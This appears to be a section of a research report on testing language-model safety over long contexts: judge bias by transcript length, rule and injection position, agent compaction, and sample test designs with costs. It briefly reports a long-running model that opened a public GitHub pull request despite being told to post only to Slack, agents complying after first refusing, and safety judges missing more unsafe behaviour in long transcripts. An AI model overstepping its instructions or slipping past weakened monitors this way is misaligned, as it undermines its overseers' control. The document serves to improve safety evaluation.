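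Running each test item several times gives a better estimate for that item, but it doesn't make a small set of items more representative. When the budget is limited, adding items usually improves the estimate of the average more than rerunning the same ones. Repeated runs are most useful for measuring rare failures and for distinguishing the effect of position from random variation.

Most large tests use a language model as the judge, and its error rate may depend on transcript length. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe behavior in short transcripts and 60% in long ones, and wrongly flags 2% of safe behavior in both. If the true unsafe rate is 10% at both lengths, the judge will report 10.8% for short transcripts and 7.8% for long ones. The tested model would seem to become safer as the context grew. *Classifier Context Rot* found that frontier models catch less unsafe behavior in longer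 transcripts.

If a judge catches a fraction s of unsafe cases and wrongly flags a fraction f of safe ones, the true unsafe rate is

u = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Estimating s and f requires human labels at each length and position. Wang and colleagues' judge agreed with the human annotator on all 50 examples they checked, but with a sample that small, its error rate could still be about 6%. When the request and response are enough to decide, a simpler precaution is to show the judge only those, without the padding.

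Response length can also bias a judge. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested this by pairing each harmful prompt with either a short refusal or one lengthened with empty text. The judge gave both the safest score. The test covered only refusals, so a judge might still rate a long, cautious answer as safe when it contains harmful instructions.

The results also depend on what the judge counts as safe. Fu and colleagues counted partial answers as safe, so a model weakened by a long context could score better by giving only half of a harmful answer. Reporting refusals, partial answers and full answers separately would show whether a higher score came from more refusals or from more partial answers.

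### What existing tests vary and omit

| Test | What it varies | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (requests with documents) | Order of request and document, topic, length | Harmless requests, separate results for each order |
| Chen and colleagues (guardrails) | Five positions, eight lengths, padding type | Harm spread over several passages |
| Hadeliya and colleagues (agent tasks) | Length, four padding types, padding before or after the task | A task in the middle of the padding |
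| Fu and colleagues (stated and inferred requests) | Length, division of the request, four regions of the context | Position results for most of the 15 models |
| Liu and colleagues (injections) | Three positions, document format, attacker's aim | Agents, a constant type of text around the injection |
| Wang and colleagues (compaction) | First, middle or last user message, length, wording, repetition | Several compactions in one session |

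LongGuard comes closest to a complete test, because it places safe items at the same positions as unsafe ones and includes a repeated-item control. But it tests classifiers, which only have to label text. None of the table's tests of assistants or agents combines a full grid of depths and lengths with harmless look-alikes, a check of ability, and repeated runs.

### What developers report

Developers publish safety results in the system cards or model cards that accompany a model's release. These often group tests by number of messages or type of task, neither of which is the same as position. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a refusal test of single-turn requests, in which the user sends just one message. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 separates single-turn from multi-turn tests. The model answered badly slightly more often than other recent Claude models when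 a harmful request came in a single message, while its multi-turn results were about as good as those of Mythos 5. However, a multi-turn test can be short, and its harmful request may still come last.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also covers agents, using AgentHarm for harmful tasks and AgentDojo for prompt injection. The same model's behavior on AgentHarm changed greatly when Hadeliya and colleagues added padding, so a score on the standard benchmark is weak evidence of how a model behaves late in a long session.

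OpenAI has published more about long sessions outside its system cards, including its May 2026 results for ChatGPT's sensitive conversations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one case, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but it opened a public pull request on GitHub because a benchmark's instructions called for one. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

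It is unclear whether any major developer publishes refusal rates by depth or distance. Developers that already run long tests could record token counts and group their existing results by distance with little extra work. Those results would only suggest which distances to investigate, because longer sessions usually also contain harder tasks.

### Agents and compaction

An agent's context changes with every step. If a 500-token rule is at the top and each step adds 3,000 tokens, the rule's share of the context falls from 14% after one step to 0.6% after 30, when the rule is 90,000 tokens from the next action. The test software should therefore record the rule's depth, its distance from the action and its share of the context at every action that could break the rule.

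Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step had a 1% chance of a violation regardless of position, about 40% of 50-step sessions would contain at least one. Testers need to measure the violation rate per opportunity as well as per session. For injections, they also need to record whether the agent opened the injected text, as Day and colleagues did.

To compare positions fairly, a tester can save a session at several steps and continue from copies. Each copy has the same history and next request, but with the rule in a different place. The tester needs to run each copy several times because the agent may choose different actions each time. When OpenAI replayed earlier sessions to test new safeguards, the model did not always attempt the same unwanted action again.

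In a copied history, the agent's earlier actions may reflect the rule's original position, and its messages may repeat the rule. Wang and colleagues could not create a rule-free baseline from real coding sessions because deleting the original instruction would have left its later effects in place. Scripted histories avoid this problem but are less realistic.

Testing compaction requires at least four versions of the same session:

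| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Full history with the rule | Compliance without compaction |
| Full history without the rule | How often the agent behaves safely anyway |
| Summary of the history with the rule | Compliance after compaction |
| Same summary with the rule restated after it | Compliance when the rule is present and recent |

The tester should also check whether the summary contains the rule, to tell whether the rule was lost or the agent ignored it. Another version of the test should compact the session several times, since omissions can accumulate. The tester should also record how the agent saves context, because results for one method may not apply to another. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page introducing the model of that name, describes a new way for the coding agent Codex to preserve and retrieve context when its window fills, where earlier models relied on compaction.

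Scoring has to cover the whole session. An agent may refuse after it has already sent data, or refuse at first and comply later. *BLINDSPOT* reports how often an unsafe completion follows an initial refusal, which a count of first responses would miss.

### A minimum version and a full version

The table gives two possible designs for testing refusal. To test whether a model follows standing instructions, a tester would replace the harmful items with requests that conflict with a rule. To test whether it resists injections, the tester would use documents containing an injection as the harmful items and the same documents without the injection as the harmless ones.

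| Part of the test | Minimum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Context lengths | 8,000 and 128,000 tokens | 8,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens |
| Positions | 3 | 5 |
| Harmful items, alone and in every context | 200 × 7 = 1,400 runs | 500 × 21 = 10,500 runs |
| Harmless look-alikes, alone and in every context | 200 × 7 = 1,400 | 500 × 21 = 10,500 |
| Recall questions | 50 × 6 = 300 | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |
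| Padding alone | 50 × 2 = 100 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Repeated harmful item | None | 200 × 4 = 800 |
| Two other padding types, another role, reversed order | None | 400 items × 4 changes × 5 positions = 8,000 |
| Four extra runs of the same prompts | None | 200 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 |
| Fresh harmful items at the worst position and the end | None | 500 × 2 = 1,000 |
| Total | 3,200 runs | 37,200 runs |

The full version changes padding, role and order one at a time, and only at 128,000 tokens. Testing every combination of them at every length and position, five times each, would take 1.2 million runs. Changing them one at a time takes fewer runs but could miss some combined effects, such as a role that matters only with one type of padding.

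If about 11% of items give different results at two positions, as in the McNemar example, 200 items give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 7 points. With 500 items, the detectable difference is about 4 points. The minimum version can therefore find a serious weakness but can't establish that a model is equally safe at every position.

The minimum version processes about 190 million input tokens and the full version about 6 billion. At $2 per million tokens, they would cost roughly $400 and $12,000, not counting generating and judging the answers. Published experiments fall in a similar range. Veseli and colleagues estimated a cost of about $10,000 for their full set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo, and Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on one experiment with GPT-5.4-mini and 220,000-token histories. Testing agents would cost more because each session involves many calls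 to the model.

Reusing the same padding before different items can save computation, because the system can keep the padding's key-value cache. This works only for items placed late in the context, since an item at the top changes the vectors of everything after it. Reuse also makes the results depend heavily on a few padding texts, so a tester should still use many different ones.

Controlled tests are artificial, and a model might detect that it is being tested when a harmful request appears among unrelated encyclopedia articles. Real sessions are more convincing but rarely allow a clean comparison between positions. Evaluators can combine the two by using controlled tests to find weak positions, then checking those positions in sessions that match actual use in length, tools and documents. OpenAI recommends evaluations that match the length of real sessions, and it turned failures from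 internal use into new tests. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behavior in deployment.
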